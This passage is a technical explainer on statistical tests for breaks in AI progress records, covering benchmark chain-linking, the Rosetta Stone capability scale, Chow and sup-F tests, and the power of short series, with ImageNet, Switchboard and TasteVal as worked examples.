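To preserve a jump that coincides with a change of benchmark, the analyst has to know how hard the new test is compared with the old one. *Chain-linking* estimates this by running the same system on both. If the system has an error rate of 20% on the old test and 40% on the new one, the analyst halves every later error rate on the new test before adding it to the old series. Any mistake in that ratio shifts all later results by the same proportion, which looks identical to a jump in log error. Averaging the ratio over several systems reduces the mistake, but each further change of benchmark adds a new one.

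In the autumn 1997 speech recognition evaluation, the lowest error over two kinds of telephone call was 44.9%, according to results listed by ISIP, a speech research group. The company Dragon had 48.9%. In March 2000, the best single system, from Cambridge University, had 25.4% on a new test with the same two kinds of call. Compared directly, these figures suggest that the best error fell by 19.5 points in about two and a half years.

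However, NIST (2000), the American standards agency that ran the evaluation, also posted a late result for Dragon's 1998 system on the 2000 test, with an error of 30.0%. The 19-point drop is far more likely to come mostly from a much easier test than from improvements Dragon made in little more than a year. On the same test, Cambridge led the 1998 system by 4.6 points, and the field's progress since 1998 may have been smaller than that if Dragon's system wasn't the best of its year.

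This also weakens the case that progress was fast in the 1990s. The 1995 figure comes from yet another test, and no system in these results was scored on both that test and the one from 2000. Easier recordings could explain part of the fall from 43% to 19.3%, in which case the neural network years were never slower than the old trend.

Human transcribers can serve as the shared system. In the 2000 test, 36 of the 40 Switchboard speakers also appear in the data used to train the programs, which might have made the test too easy. Microsoft's program did have a lower error rate on those 36, 5.9% against 7.5% on the other four. But the other four were probably harder to understand, because Stolcke and Droppo found nearly the same difference, 6.0% against 7.7%, for human transcribers, who had no such training.

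The choice of people matters, though. The 2000 test has a second part, CallHome, with calls between friends and family. Microsoft's program had an error of 11.0% on CallHome and 5.8% on Switchboard. Suppose a record had followed CallHome and then switched to Switchboard with the same program. Microsoft's transcribers had errors of 11.3% on CallHome and 5.9% on Switchboard, so the link converts 5.8% to 11.1%, close to the program's actual 11.0%. IBM's transcribers, who worked more carefully and could listen to whole conversations, had errors of 6.8% and 5.1%. Their link converts 5.8% to 7.7%, so the same program appears to improve by 3.3 points. In log error that false jump is 0.35, compared with 0.45 for AlexNet.

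When a benchmark's scoring changes, the old and new scores also need to be linked. Faria and colleagues corrected the Switchboard answer key and changed the scoring rules, after which even commercial programs could get below 5% error. Adding such a score to the older series without rescoring the earlier systems would again make a change in scoring look like progress.

Image recognition benchmarks from around 2012 are also hard to link because researchers trained a separate network for each one. Epoch AI lists three networks from June 2012 for *dropout*, a training technique from the University of Toronto: one for MNIST, one for another small image set and one for ImageNet. The ImageNet network took about 45 times as much compute as the MNIST one. The benchmarks therefore share a method rather than a network, and any link based on that method also reflects how much effort researchers put into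 each version.

### Stitching many benchmarks at once

Chain-linking handles one changeover at a time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead fits all benchmarks together, with the equation

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

The score is the share of benchmark b that model m gets right. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which is large when its tasks are all about equally hard. Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), not a standard deviation. The function turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

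The data are 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. The study uses least squares to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the scores. Adding the same amount to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. The study therefore sets the scale's zero and unit by fixing one benchmark, a set of common-sense language questions called WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. The fit doesn't use dates, so any trend in capability comes from the scores.

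This example shows the effect of a wrong link between two benchmarks. Capability rises by exactly one unit a year. The old benchmark has difficulty 0, the new one has difficulty 3, and both have slope 1. Researchers switch to the new benchmark after year 3, and only the year 3 system has scores on both.

| Year | True capability | Score on old (%) | Score on new (%) | Estimate with difficulty wrong | Estimate with slope wrong |
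|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 73 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 88 | 27 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | – | 50 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | – | 73 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | – | 88 | 6 | 8 |

With the correct scores, the shared system has log-odds of 2 on the old test and −1 on the new one, so the new test is 3 units harder and the series continues in a straight line. If someone runs the shared system carelessly on the new test and it scores 12% instead of 27%, its log-odds there are −2. The new test then seems 4 units harder, and every later system is placed one unit too high. The yearly gains become 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, so the series shows a false jump in the year the tests changed.

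In the last column, the shared score is right, but the analyst wrongly believes that the new benchmark's slope is 0.5. Each unit of log-odds then counts as two units of capability, so the yearly gains are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. This error creates a false bend instead of the false jump that a wrong difficulty creates.

A single system tested on both benchmarks can't rule out errors in both difficulty and slope, because it gives one equation for two unknowns. Two systems are enough to estimate both but leave no data to check the estimates. Linking two benchmarks therefore requires at least three shared systems, preferably with scores well away from 0% and 100% on both tests. The Rosetta Stone study keeps only models with scores on at least four benchmarks for a similar reason.

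More overlap doesn't help if the shared systems are unusual. Anthropic's Claude models do better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and worse on one that involves images. If they were the only models scored on both the older benchmarks and a new programming test, the new test would look easier than it is, and other companies' later models would be rated too low for their scores on it.

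The newest benchmarks are the most weakly linked to the others. Few models do well on them, so most scores fall on the flat bottom of the logistic curve, where a large difference in capability hardly changes the score. According to the study, the fit probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. If a model suddenly does well on one, its capability may then be overestimated until results from other models that also have scores on older tests bring the difficulty estimate down.

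The study places a break in the spring of 2024, after which the capability of the best models rose by 0.69 units a year instead of 0.35. Wrong links between benchmarks could have exaggerated that change, and the same procedure often reported an acceleration in simulations that had none. The data for this period are still far better than those for 2012, when few image recognition programs had scores on several benchmarks, which would have left little data for linking the benchmarks into one series.

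## Tests for a break at a known or unknown date

Two lines always fit a record at least as well as one, so a test for a break compares the improvement in fit with what chance alone would produce. The test's result depends heavily on whether the analyst chose the break date before or after seeing the data.

### The Chow test on the ImageNet winners

For a date fixed in advance, the usual tool is the Chow test, after the economist Gregory Chow. The analyst fits one straight line to the whole record, then separate lines to the results before and after the date, and compares the residual sums of squares (RSS):

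F = [(RSS of one line − RSS of two lines)/2] / [RSS of two lines/(n − 4)]

The numerator of F is the improvement in fit divided by two, because the second line adds two coefficients, an intercept and a slope. The denominator estimates the variance of the scatter. Two lines use four coefficients, so n results leave n − 4 independent pieces of information about that scatter. If a single line is correct, the numerator and denominator estimate the same variance, and F is typically around 1.

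For the seven ImageNet winners, with the second line starting in 2012, the statistic in raw error is

F = [(32.6 − 8.3)/2] / [8.3/3] = 4.4

| Scale | RSS of one line | RSS of two lines | F | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 32.6 | 8.3 | 4.4 | 0.13 |
| Log error | 0.131 | 0.053 | 2.2 | 0.25 |
| Reciprocal of error | 109.2 | 28.6 | 4.2 | 0.13 |

These figures use unrounded errors where ImageNet lists them. With percentages rounded to one decimal place, the figure for the two lines is 8.1 instead of 8.3, and F is 4.5.

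With seven results and independent, normally distributed errors, the p-value is (1 + 2F/3)^(−3/2), which reaches 0.05 at an F of 9.6. F is well below 9.6 on all three scales. Fitting two lines instead of one would have to reduce the sum of squared residuals by 86% to reach that threshold, but in raw error it reduces the sum by 74%.

Therefore, this test can't establish or rule out a break in 2012 with only seven data points. The estimated jump is a drop of 8.1 points in raw error, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 20.7 points to a rise of 4.4. That range includes both no jump and a drop more than twice as large as the estimate.

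Adding the 2017 winner changes F to 5.0 for raw error, 1.2 for log error and 6.9 for the reciprocal, and lowers the threshold to 6.94. The reciprocal now falls just short of the threshold (p = 0.051), although its record looks more like a smooth curve than a broken line. A Chow test can also reject a single line when the data follow a smooth curve, because it compares one line with two, and one line fits a curve poorly.

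### Testing for a jump or a bend alone

The Chow test responds to a jump, a bend or both, and it pays for that breadth by estimating two extra coefficients. An analyst who cares about only one shape can add one term to the straight line and compute

F = (RSS without the term − RSS with it) / [RSS with it/(n − k)]

where k is the number of coefficients in the larger model. For a jump or bend alone, k is 3. The same formula can test one shape against the other. Neither a pure jump nor a pure bend is a special case of the other, so the analyst fits both terms together (k = 4) and checks how much the fit suffers when each is dropped.

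| Scale | Jump alone | Bend alone | Jump, allowing for a bend | Bend, allowing for a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 10.6 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Log error | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Reciprocal of error | 4.3 | 11.2 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| 5% threshold | 7.7 | 7.7 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

Two results are significant: a jump in raw error (p = 0.03) and a bend in its reciprocal (also p = 0.03). Someone who believed in either a jump or a bend could therefore report a correctly calculated result that supports that belief.

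Neither figure identifies the shape, because each test also responds to the other shape. For seven noiseless yearly results with a pure bend in the third year, the test for a jump alone gives an F of 8.0, which is above the threshold, and estimates a jump in the wrong direction. The bend test gives the same F for a noiseless pure jump. A significant result from either test is therefore evidence against a single straight line, but the evidence about shape is in the last two columns, where no result passes the threshold on any scale. The raw errors lean towards a jump and the other two scales towards a bend, but seven results are too few to decide between them.

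Climate scientists face the same choice when a weather station moves or changes its instruments. *New techniques for climate data homogenization* (Wang, 2008) lists a test called TPR3 for jumps in a series with a constant slope and another, TPR4, for jumps, changes of slope or both. TPR3 is the better choice if the slope is constant, as it may be when a thermometer moves to a new site, but on an AI benchmark the slope may well change too.

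### Why 2012 was not fixed in advance

The thresholds so far and the earlier p-value of 0.17 are valid only if the analyst would have tested 2012 regardless of the winning errors. That is hard to believe, because 2012 is famous for AlexNet's low error.

The 2012 date is only partly independent of the scores. The first deep network entered the competition that year, which anyone could have known without seeing the results, so a test of whether progress changed when the method changed can take its date from the method. But new methods enter contests every year, and few people would single out the first year of a method that finished fifth. Some correction for searching over dates is therefore still needed, and there is no formula for how much.

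The 2012 date would be independent of the data if the test used a different record that played no part in making 2012 famous. But analysts also choose which benchmark to examine. If none of the 1,079 record curves that Ott and colleagues sorted contained a break, a test at the 5% level would still flag about 54 of them, and people would write about those rather than the rest.

### Searching every date

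Lund and Shi (2025), in *Single Changepoint Procedures*, reserve the word "breakpoint" for a date known beforehand and call an unknown one a "changepoint". For a changepoint, the analyst searches. Casini and Perron trace the idea to Richard Quandt, who in 1960 suggested computing the test at every possible date and keeping the largest value. In a trend line this is the sup-F test:

1. Choose the admissible dates, leaving out those too close to either end.
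2. Compute the Chow statistic at each date.
3. Take the largest one. Its date is the estimated break date, and is also the date at which two lines leave the smallest RSS.
4. Compare it with a threshold that allows for the search.

The fourth step delayed the theory for decades. If there is no break, d and g are both zero and the equation for the trend is the same for every τ, so the break date has no meaning. The usual large-sample theory requires every parameter to have a meaning under the null hypothesis, but the break date has one only under the alternative. Statisticians call this Davies' problem, after Robert Davies, who described it in 1977. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, worked out the distribution of the largest statistic for a wide class of models.

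Searching for the break date raises the significance threshold by more than adding one coefficient would, because the search tries many dates, each with its own chance of a fluke. The corrected thresholds in Andrews (2003), a note under the same title, apply to a statistic that equals 2F when two coefficients can change. Without a search, the 5% threshold is 6.0 for two coefficients and 7.8 for three. Searching over the middle 70% of the record raises the two-coefficient threshold to 11.7.

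Leaving out dates near the ends of the record is called trimming, and it is necessary. Near an end, one of the two lines is fitted to only a few results and can fit their noise. Lund and Shi show that for a change in the average of a series, the largest standardised difference grows without limit as the series gets longer if every date is allowed. With 5% trimmed from each end, the significance threshold is 3.10 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a date fixed in advance. A difference of 3.10 standard errors would have a p-value of 0.002 at a fixed date, but it is only borderline when the test searches for the date.

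Andrews' threshold of 11.7 rises to 12.8 if the search covers the middle 90% of the series, so analysts should decide how much to trim before looking at the data. Even after trimming, false alarms are spread unevenly. Wang finds many more near the ends of a series than in the middle, and proposes multiplying the statistic by a factor that evens them out. This matters for ImageNet because AlexNet is the third of seven results.

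Here are the Chow statistics for every date that leaves at least two winners on each side.

| Second line starts in | Raw error | Log error | Reciprocal of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 2013 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 13.6 |
| 2014 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 13.5 |
| 2015 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 11.9 |

In raw error, 2012 and 2015 are practically tied. This test therefore supports a break at AlexNet, the 2012 winner, no more strongly than a break at ResNet, the 2015 winner, which would be a slowdown. On the reciprocal scale, 2012 is the worst of the four dates.

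The reciprocal's F of 13.6 exceeds the Chow threshold of 9.6, which applies to a date fixed in advance. It also exceeds Andrews' threshold for a search, which is 5.9 after halving, but that figure is for long series. It is too low for seven results, since the threshold for a search can't be lower than the one for a fixed date. Casini and Perron add that such thresholds rely on explanatory variables behaving the same way throughout the sample. A time trend doesn't, since it rises from the first year to the last.

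A cruder correction is to multiply the smallest p-value by the number of dates searched, which works for records of any length if the errors are independent and normal. The statistic of 13.6 for the reciprocal has a p-value of 0.031 at a fixed date, so after a search over four dates the p-value is at most 0.13. For raw error the bound is 0.52. The correction is too strict when neighbouring dates give similar statistics, as they do here, but the true p-value for the reciprocal would be significant only if it were well under half the bound.

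A better way to get a threshold is to simulate it for the record at hand. Casini and Perron recommend considering this method, called a bootstrap, when the standard thresholds are unreliable. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews' thresholds perform poorly when the explanatory variables are persistent or the scatter changes over time. They used a "wild" bootstrap, which keeps each residual at its date and multiplies it by a random number. Changing scatter is a concern for ImageNet because an error rate near zero has less room to vary than one near 28%.

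This mistake has affected climate research. The two-line methods that climate scientists used until about 2002 found too many breaks at undocumented dates, according to an abstract that the British Antarctic Survey reproduces with its software. Lund and Reeves showed this and proposed a simple revision of the method.

### Joined lines with an unknown date

The search above lets the two lines part company at the break. If they have to meet, the break date can fall anywhere between two results, and trying every date is less convenient. Vito Muggeo published a widely used shortcut in 2003. It starts from a guess τ₀ and replaces the ramp with an approximation that is linear in the unknown date:

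g·max(0, t − τ) ≈ g·max(0, t − τ₀) − g·(τ − τ₀)·1[t > τ₀]

The last term is a jump at τ₀. So the analyst fits a line with a bend and a jump at the guessed date, and reads the size of the jump as a measure of how wrong the guess was. If the fitted jump is d, the next guess is

τ₁ = τ₀ − d/g

which is the point where the two fitted lines meet. The analyst repeats this until the jump vanishes.

Starting halfway between the 2011 and 2012 competitions, the ImageNet winners give three different outcomes:

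- **Log error:** the lines meet at 2011.1. That is still between the same two results, so the next fit is identical and the method stops. Log error falls by 0.09 a year before the bend and 0.46 after it.
- **Reciprocal of error:** the first step leads to 2012.1, which moves AlexNet to the earlier line. The second leads to 2012.9, where the method stops.
- **Raw error:** the lines meet in 2004, long before the first competition, so the method finds no bend within the record.

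In log error, the joined lines leave exactly the same residuals as the two unjoined lines with a break in 2012. They also have the same number of free parameters, because they have a free break date instead of a free jump size.

Muggeo's method estimates a date but doesn't test whether there is a bend, and Davies' problem applies to joined lines just as it does to unjoined ones. Davies published an upper bound for such cases in 1987. Let S(τ) be the estimated change of slope at each candidate date divided by its standard error, M the largest value of S, and V the total distance that S travels up and down across the candidates. For a change in one specified direction,

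p ≤ Φ(−M) + V·exp(−M²/2)/√(8π)

where Φ(−M) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −M. The first term is the p-value without a search. The second is the price of searching, and it grows with V, because a statistic that swings widely from date to date has had more independent chances to reach a high value. This too is a large-sample result, so it would be unsafe on seven points.

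### More than one break

Casini and Perron report that tests for a single break can lose a great deal of power when the record contains two. Detection is harder when the first and third stretches look alike. On Switchboard, for example, word error may have fallen quickly, then slowly, then quickly again, so any single division puts some fast and some slow progress on the same side.

In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for finding several breaks. A long series has too many combinations of break dates to try them all, but the combinations reuse the same stretches. A record of n results has at most n(n + 1)/2 stretches, or 28 for seven winners. The computer fits a line to each admissible stretch once and stores its RSS. It then finds the best way to divide the first few results into two stretches, does the same for each longer part of the record starting from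 the first result, and uses the stored answers to find the best division into three, and so on.

Choosing the number of breaks takes further tests. One compares no breaks with a given number. The "double maximum" test compares no breaks with any number up to a limit, and Casini and Perron consider a limit of five enough. A sequential test checks whether one more break would improve the fit by more than chance would. Casini and Perron advise against starting with the sequential test, because the analyst may stop before trying two breaks if the first alone doesn't improve the fit much. They prefer to establish with a double maximum test that there is at least one break before counting the breaks.

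If a linear trend has several breaks, their dates have to be estimated together. In many other models, an analyst can find the most important break, hold it fixed, look for the next, and end up with the right dates, but Casini and Perron cite a 2017 result that this method fails for breaks in a linear trend.

Short records rarely have enough data points to test for several breaks. Each unjoined line has two coefficients, so a model with two breaks has six, which leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating scatter in the ImageNet winners' results. A model with three breaks would need eight coefficients, more than the number of winners.

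### A search on seventeen models

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a study of recent language models, shows how to run such a search on a short record. It measures how well models design experiments and interpret the results on eight machine-learning research tasks. The model under test proposes experiments, and a second model, the same in every run, writes the code. Human experts attempt the same tasks under the same conditions.

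Jaffe and Sherburn compute two measures from these runs. The *compute multiplier* is the computing time the best human attempt needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. A model that reaches the score in half the time has a multiplier of 2. The *performance multiplier* compares final scores, regardless of the time taken. They plot both on a log scale against model release date, and use only the 17 models that were at the frontier at release for the trend.

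The search computes a Chow statistic at every release date that leaves at least three models on each side. To see how large the maximum gets by chance, Jaffe and Sherburn fit a single line to the record and add randomly drawn residuals to it, building 3,000 artificial records with no break. The p-value is the share of artificial records whose largest Chow statistic is at least as large as the real record's. They run the full search on every artificial record, so the p-value accounts for testing many dates, whatever the record's length and the spacing of its dates.

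For the compute multiplier, the largest F is 26.5 (p < 0.001), at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before that date and every 3.0 months after it. Fitting two lines instead of one reduces the sum of squared residuals by about 80%, not much more than the 74% for the ImageNet winners in raw error. The F is six times as large as the winners' F mainly because the 17 models leave 13 residual degrees of freedom, compared with three for the seven winners.

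The performance multiplier has its largest F at the same date, but it is only 7.2, with a p-value of 0.12, so Jaffe and Sherburn keep a single trend for this measure, with a doubling every 14.6 months. If the date had been fixed in advance, an F of 7.2 with 17 models would have had a p-value of about 0.008. Most of the difference between the two p-values comes from searching over dates. A single trend is a sensible default, though the peak at the same date is a hint that the same change may be present in a weaker form.

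The same runs show a clear break in the compute multiplier but none in the performance multiplier, probably in large part because of the choice of scale. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 the compute multiplier rose about ninefold, and from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the best model tested, it rose about eightfold in much less time. The performance multiplier rose 3.2-fold over the first period and 1.6-fold over the second. When extra computing time brings diminishing gains in score, a modest improvement in the final score can correspond to a very large saving of time. The claim that progress in designing experiments sped up in December 2025 is therefore about computing time saved, and the final scores give it little support.

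The rule of at least three models on each side, which matches the minimum that Shi and colleagues set, would exclude 2012 as a possible break date for ImageNet, because only two winners came before AlexNet. Without such a rule, a search tends to choose breaks that leave segments short enough to fit perfectly.

Jaffe and Sherburn also test how uncertainty about the break date affects their estimate of the later trend. They draw tasks, and runs within tasks, at random 1,000 times and recompute every model's multiplier. With the break fixed at 11 December 2025, the 95% interval for the later doubling time is 2.3 to 4.8 months. When they search for the break date again in each draw, the interval widens to 1.7 to 5.0 months. The break falls on 11 December in only 48% of these draws and on the release of GPT-5.4 in another 20%. In most of the rest, it falls on the release of another nearby model.

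The evidence for an acceleration is stronger than the evidence for its date. The interval for the doubling time before the break is very wide, at 6.6 to 54 months, because only six models came before the break, but it lies entirely above the interval for the later doubling time. The median later doubling time is 2.5 months when the fitted lines are joined and 2.7 months when they are separate. The break is most sensitive to the newest results. Without the last two models, it passes the 5% threshold in 82% of draws, compared with at least 91% under every other variation.

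Both intervals are probably still too narrow. Every draw contains the same 17 models on the same release dates, so the intervals account for chance variation in the tasks and runs but not in which models companies built.

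## How often short series miss a real break or report a false one

Jaffe and Sherburn found a clear break with 17 language models, but the results of seven ImageNet winners did not settle whether there was one. An analyst can calculate beforehand how large a break must be to be detectable in a given record. This size depends on the number of results, the years they cover, their scatter around the trend and the position of the break.

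### The smallest break that a record can reveal

Suppose a record has n evenly spaced results over T years, with independent errors of standard deviation σ, and the analyst fixes the break date at the midpoint in advance. One line goes through each half, and the jump is the gap between the two lines where they face each other. A line fitted to m results is least certain at its ends, where its height has a variance of about 4σ²/m. Each half has n/2 results, so each line's end has a variance of 8σ²/n and the gap has 16σ²/n. The standard error of the jump, which is the square root of that variance, is about

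4σ/√n

For the bend, the slope of a line through m results over L years has a variance of about 12σ²/(mL²). Each half has n/2 results over T/2 years, which gives 96σ²/(nT²), and the difference between the two slopes has twice that. Its standard error is about

13.9σ/(T√n)

Joining the lines doesn't change this figure when the break is at the midpoint, because errors in the gap and the slope change are then uncorrelated.

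An estimate passes the 5% threshold if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A test misses a true break of exactly that size about half the time. For a test to detect a break 80% of the time, the break has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). With ten results over ten years, that means a jump of roughly 3.5σ or a slope change of roughly 1.2σ a year. By the end of the ten years, that slope change moves the record about 6σ from its old path, much further than a jump has to move it for the same chance of detection.

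These sizes assume that the analyst knows σ. Estimating it from the same ten results raises them to about 4.1σ and 1.4σ a year.

A longer record helps with both shapes, but much more with bends. The table assumes one result a year and a known σ.

| Years of annual results | Detectable jump | Detectable bend (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5σ | 1.2σ |
| 20 | 2.5σ | 0.43σ |
| 40 | 1.8σ | 0.15σ |

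The same formula gives the record length needed to detect a doubling of the rate of progress. If the old rate is b a year, the slope also changes by b, and detecting the change takes about (38.8σ/b)^(2/3) annual results with the break in the middle, where σ is the scatter around the two fitted lines. ImageNet's log error fell by 0.09 between 2010 and 2011, and σ is about 0.13. Detecting a doubling of that rate would therefore take about 15 competitions, compared with the eight that ImageNet held.

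### Breaks near the ends, and searched dates

If a share λ of the record comes before the break, the standard error of a bend with joined lines is about

√3·σ/(T√n·[λ(1 − λ)]^(3/2))

This equals the earlier figure when the break is at the midpoint of the record. It is about twice as large when a fifth of the record lies on one side of the break, and 4.6 times as large when a tenth does.

Jumps behave differently. The next table gives the detectable sizes for ten annual results, again with 80% power and a known σ. Its first row differs slightly from the approximations because the table uses exact values.

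| Results before the break | Jump, slope unchanged | Jump, slope may change | Bend, lines joined (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6σ | 3.7σ | 1.3σ |
| 3 | 3.2σ | 4.7σ | 1.6σ |
| 2 | 3.1σ | 6.5σ | 2.5σ |
| 1 | 3.5σ | cannot be estimated | 6.9σ |

If the slope stays the same, a jump is slightly easier to detect away from the middle of the record, because a step in the middle looks more like a steady trend. In a long record, it is harder to detect than at the midpoint only in roughly the first or last 9%. If the slope may have changed too, an early jump is hard to detect because the analyst has to extrapolate a line from very few results. A late jump is easier to detect because the earlier results predict the next one well. With eight results before the jump and two after it, the smallest detectable jump is about 3.6σ. A bend is as hard to detect with only two results after it as with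 only two before it.

AlexNet comes near the start of the series, where a jump is harder to detect. If its true jump was 8 points and the scatter was 1.6 points, as estimated from the winners of 2012 to 2016, a test that allows the slope to change would have detected the jump only about three times in ten, compared with nearly eight times in ten for a test that assumes an unchanged slope. The lack of a significant jump when the slope is allowed to change is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

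A bend in 2012 is no easier to detect. With the lines joined and σ estimated from the data, the slope would have had to change by about 5 points a year for 80% power, more than the winners' average improvement of 4.6 points a year. In log error, the detectable change is about 0.42 a year, compared with an average improvement of 0.37.

Low power also exaggerates the size of the breaks that are detected. When power is 50%, significant estimates average about 1.4 times the true size, because only the larger half of the estimates reaches significance. In the ImageNet test with a free slope, an estimated jump has to reach about 12 points to be significant. If the true jump was 8 points, a significant estimate would typically overstate it by half or more.

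If the break date is unknown and has to be searched for, a break must be even larger to be detected. With Lund and Shi's threshold of 3.10 standard errors as a rough guide, a jump in a series of ten results must be about 5σ to be detectable, and a slope change must be about 1.7σ a year. These figures are probably too low, because the threshold comes from long series.

### Errors that persist from year to year

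All these figures assume that errors are independent from year to year. A common alternative models the error in year t as e(t) = φ·e(t − 1) + u(t), where u(t) is a fresh shock and φ (phi) is the share of last year's error that carries over. In a long record, this multiplies the variance of a trend estimate by (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) compared with independent errors of the same size. With φ = 0.5, the variance triples and the true standard error is 1.7 times what the usual formula gives. A test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time then gives them about 26% of the time.

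If φ = 1, errors never fade, and the record is a *random walk with drift*:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + b + u(t)

In a series with a unit root, the drift b is the average yearly gain, and a jump is only a large shock. The analyst can still test whether one year's gain is unusually large compared with the others. If the shocks have standard deviation s, a jump among ten results has to be about 3.0s for 80% power. Even an endless record would lower this only to 2.8s, because the shock in the year of the jump never averages out.

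A bend in a random walk is a change in the average yearly gain. With ten results and a break near the middle, that change has to be about 1.9s a year to be detected. Having four times as many results halves the smallest detectable change in a random walk, but reduces it to an eighth when errors are independent.

Analyzing a random walk as a straight line with independent errors produces false slope changes. With ten results and a known break date at the midpoint, the true standard error of the estimated slope change is about 2.2 times what the usual formula gives. A test meant to give false alarms in 5% of records then gives them in very roughly a third. The test for a jump at a fixed date is much less affected in such a short record, because its true standard error is only about 14% larger than the formula gives.

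AI records probably lie between the two cases, since discoveries tend to last but a contest winner may owe part of its lead to good tuning that the next winner lacks. Ten results are too few to show how much carries over from one result to the next. Otto (2020) points out in *Unit Root Testing with Slowly Varying Trends* that even in long economic series, persistent errors around a curved trend are hard to distinguish from a random walk.

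### Tests that allow for both kinds of error

Casini and Perron describe three tests that don't require assuming whether shocks fade or last, because their false alarm rate is the same either way, at least in long series. Timothy Vogelsang proposed the first in 2001. It adjusts the break statistic with a second statistic that measures how persistent the errors are, so the same threshold works in both cases. It had little power to detect breaks when the errors followed a random walk, so Vogelsang recommended using it together with another test, which works well for random walks but has very little power when shocks fade.

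Two later methods, both from 2009, do better. Harvey and colleagues fit the trend once to the record itself, which suits fading shocks, and once to the yearly gains, which suits permanent ones. Their statistic is a weighted average of the two results, with weights that depend on the data. Perron and Yabu instead estimate how much of each error carries over:

1. Remove the fitted trend from the record and estimate φ from what remains, with a correction for the downward bias of such estimates in short series.
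2. If the estimate is within about 1/√n of 1, set it to exactly 1.
3. Subtract φ times the previous value from each value, which leaves errors that are roughly independent.
4. Test for a break in the transformed series. If the date is unknown, combine the statistics from all admissible dates.

Casini and Perron report that this test has the greatest power overall of the three. However, its second step sets any estimate above a threshold to 1, and that threshold falls from 0.9 with 100 results to 0.68 with ten. An analyst with ten results will therefore often treat fading shocks as permanent.

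If the errors are independent but the analyst assumes a random walk and compares the average gains before and after the break, the smallest detectable bend for ten results rises from about 1.2σ to 2.3σ a year. Part of the increase comes from the comparison, which uses only the first result, the last and the one at the break because the others cancel out. The rest comes from the threshold, which is too strict because it allows for shocks that accumulate.

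### When a larger break is harder to detect

Some tests become less likely to detect a break once it grows past a certain size. Casini and Perron cite simulations that Vogelsang published in 1999 of a change in the average of a series with correlated errors. In these simulations, the power of the sup-LM test, a common kind of test, could drop to zero as the change grew.

This happens because the test estimates the scatter from a model without a break. A large break then counts as scatter, and because it puts long runs of residuals on the same side, it also looks like strong persistence. Suppose ten results have no trend, and the last five are higher than the first five by a jump so large that the noise hardly matters. Around a single average, the first five residuals are negative and the last five positive. Eight of the nine neighbouring pairs have matching signs, which gives an estimated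 φ of 0.7. Correcting for that multiplies the variance by 5.7, so the jump comes out at only 1.3 standard errors, and a larger jump would not raise that figure. With a moderate jump, noise sometimes pushes the statistic past 1.96.

The remedy is to fit the break first and then estimate the scatter around the broken trend. The Chow statistic does this, so when there is only one break, its power keeps rising as the break gets larger. Casini and Perron advise against any sup-LM-type test. Single-break tests lose power on a record with two breaks for a similar reason, because the second break adds to the estimated scatter.

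### False alarms in simulated AI progress

Simulation can measure how often a method detects real breaks and how often it reports false ones, because the analyst knows whether each artificial record contains a break. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this for its method of placing many benchmarks on one capability scale. In its typical set-up, about 600 artificial models appear over ten years, and capability rises by 0.55 units a year until the rate suddenly increases. Each model takes a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and the simulation discards scores near 0% or 100%. The method then estimates the models' capabilities from the remaining scores.

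The detection rule fits two joined lines to the frontier models and estimates the date where they meet. It reports an acceleration if the later slope exceeds the earlier one by more than a chosen factor. At moderate noise, it detects a doubled rate of progress within two to three months when all new models accelerate. Noise has the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline makes detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection is 27% faster when every model accelerates than when only a quarter of them do. The size of the acceleration has little effect, and a fourfold speed-up takes only slightly less time to detect than a twofold or an eightfold one.

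Two to three months is much shorter than the years that the power formulas require for ImageNet, partly because the simulated trend is steep compared with its scatter. At the example noise level of 0.05 units, three months of doubled progress puts a model almost 3σ above the old trend, whereas ImageNet's winners improved by only about 3σ in a year.

The other reason is that the rule is lenient. In simulations without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. The rule uses the ratio of two slopes and does not account for their uncertainty. If the break date falls near the end of the record, a few good models can make the later slope very steep.

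With that many false alarms, an alarm by itself is weak evidence of a doubling. Even if the rule caught every real doubling, it would go off only 2.6 times as often after a doubling as during steady progress (1 divided by 0.38). In that case, an alarm should raise a 20% chance of a recent doubling to about 40%. The study recommends the rule only as a prompt for further investigation, calls it fairly ad hoc and suggests replacing it with established time-series methods.

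Applied to real models released since 2023, the same procedure estimates that the rate of improvement rose from 0.35 to 0.69 capability units a year in April 2024. That 1.95-fold speed-up is just below the study's twofold threshold for detection, so it doesn't count as a detected break. Including the sparser data from before 2023 lowers the ratio to about 1.7 and moves the break to mid-2024.

Growth in METR's time horizons may also have sped up, from doubling about every seven months before 2024 to about every four months from then on, or 1.75 times as fast. This makes it less likely that the speed-up is just an artefact of stitching benchmarks together, but the two findings aren't independent, because they largely concern the same companies' models over the same period.

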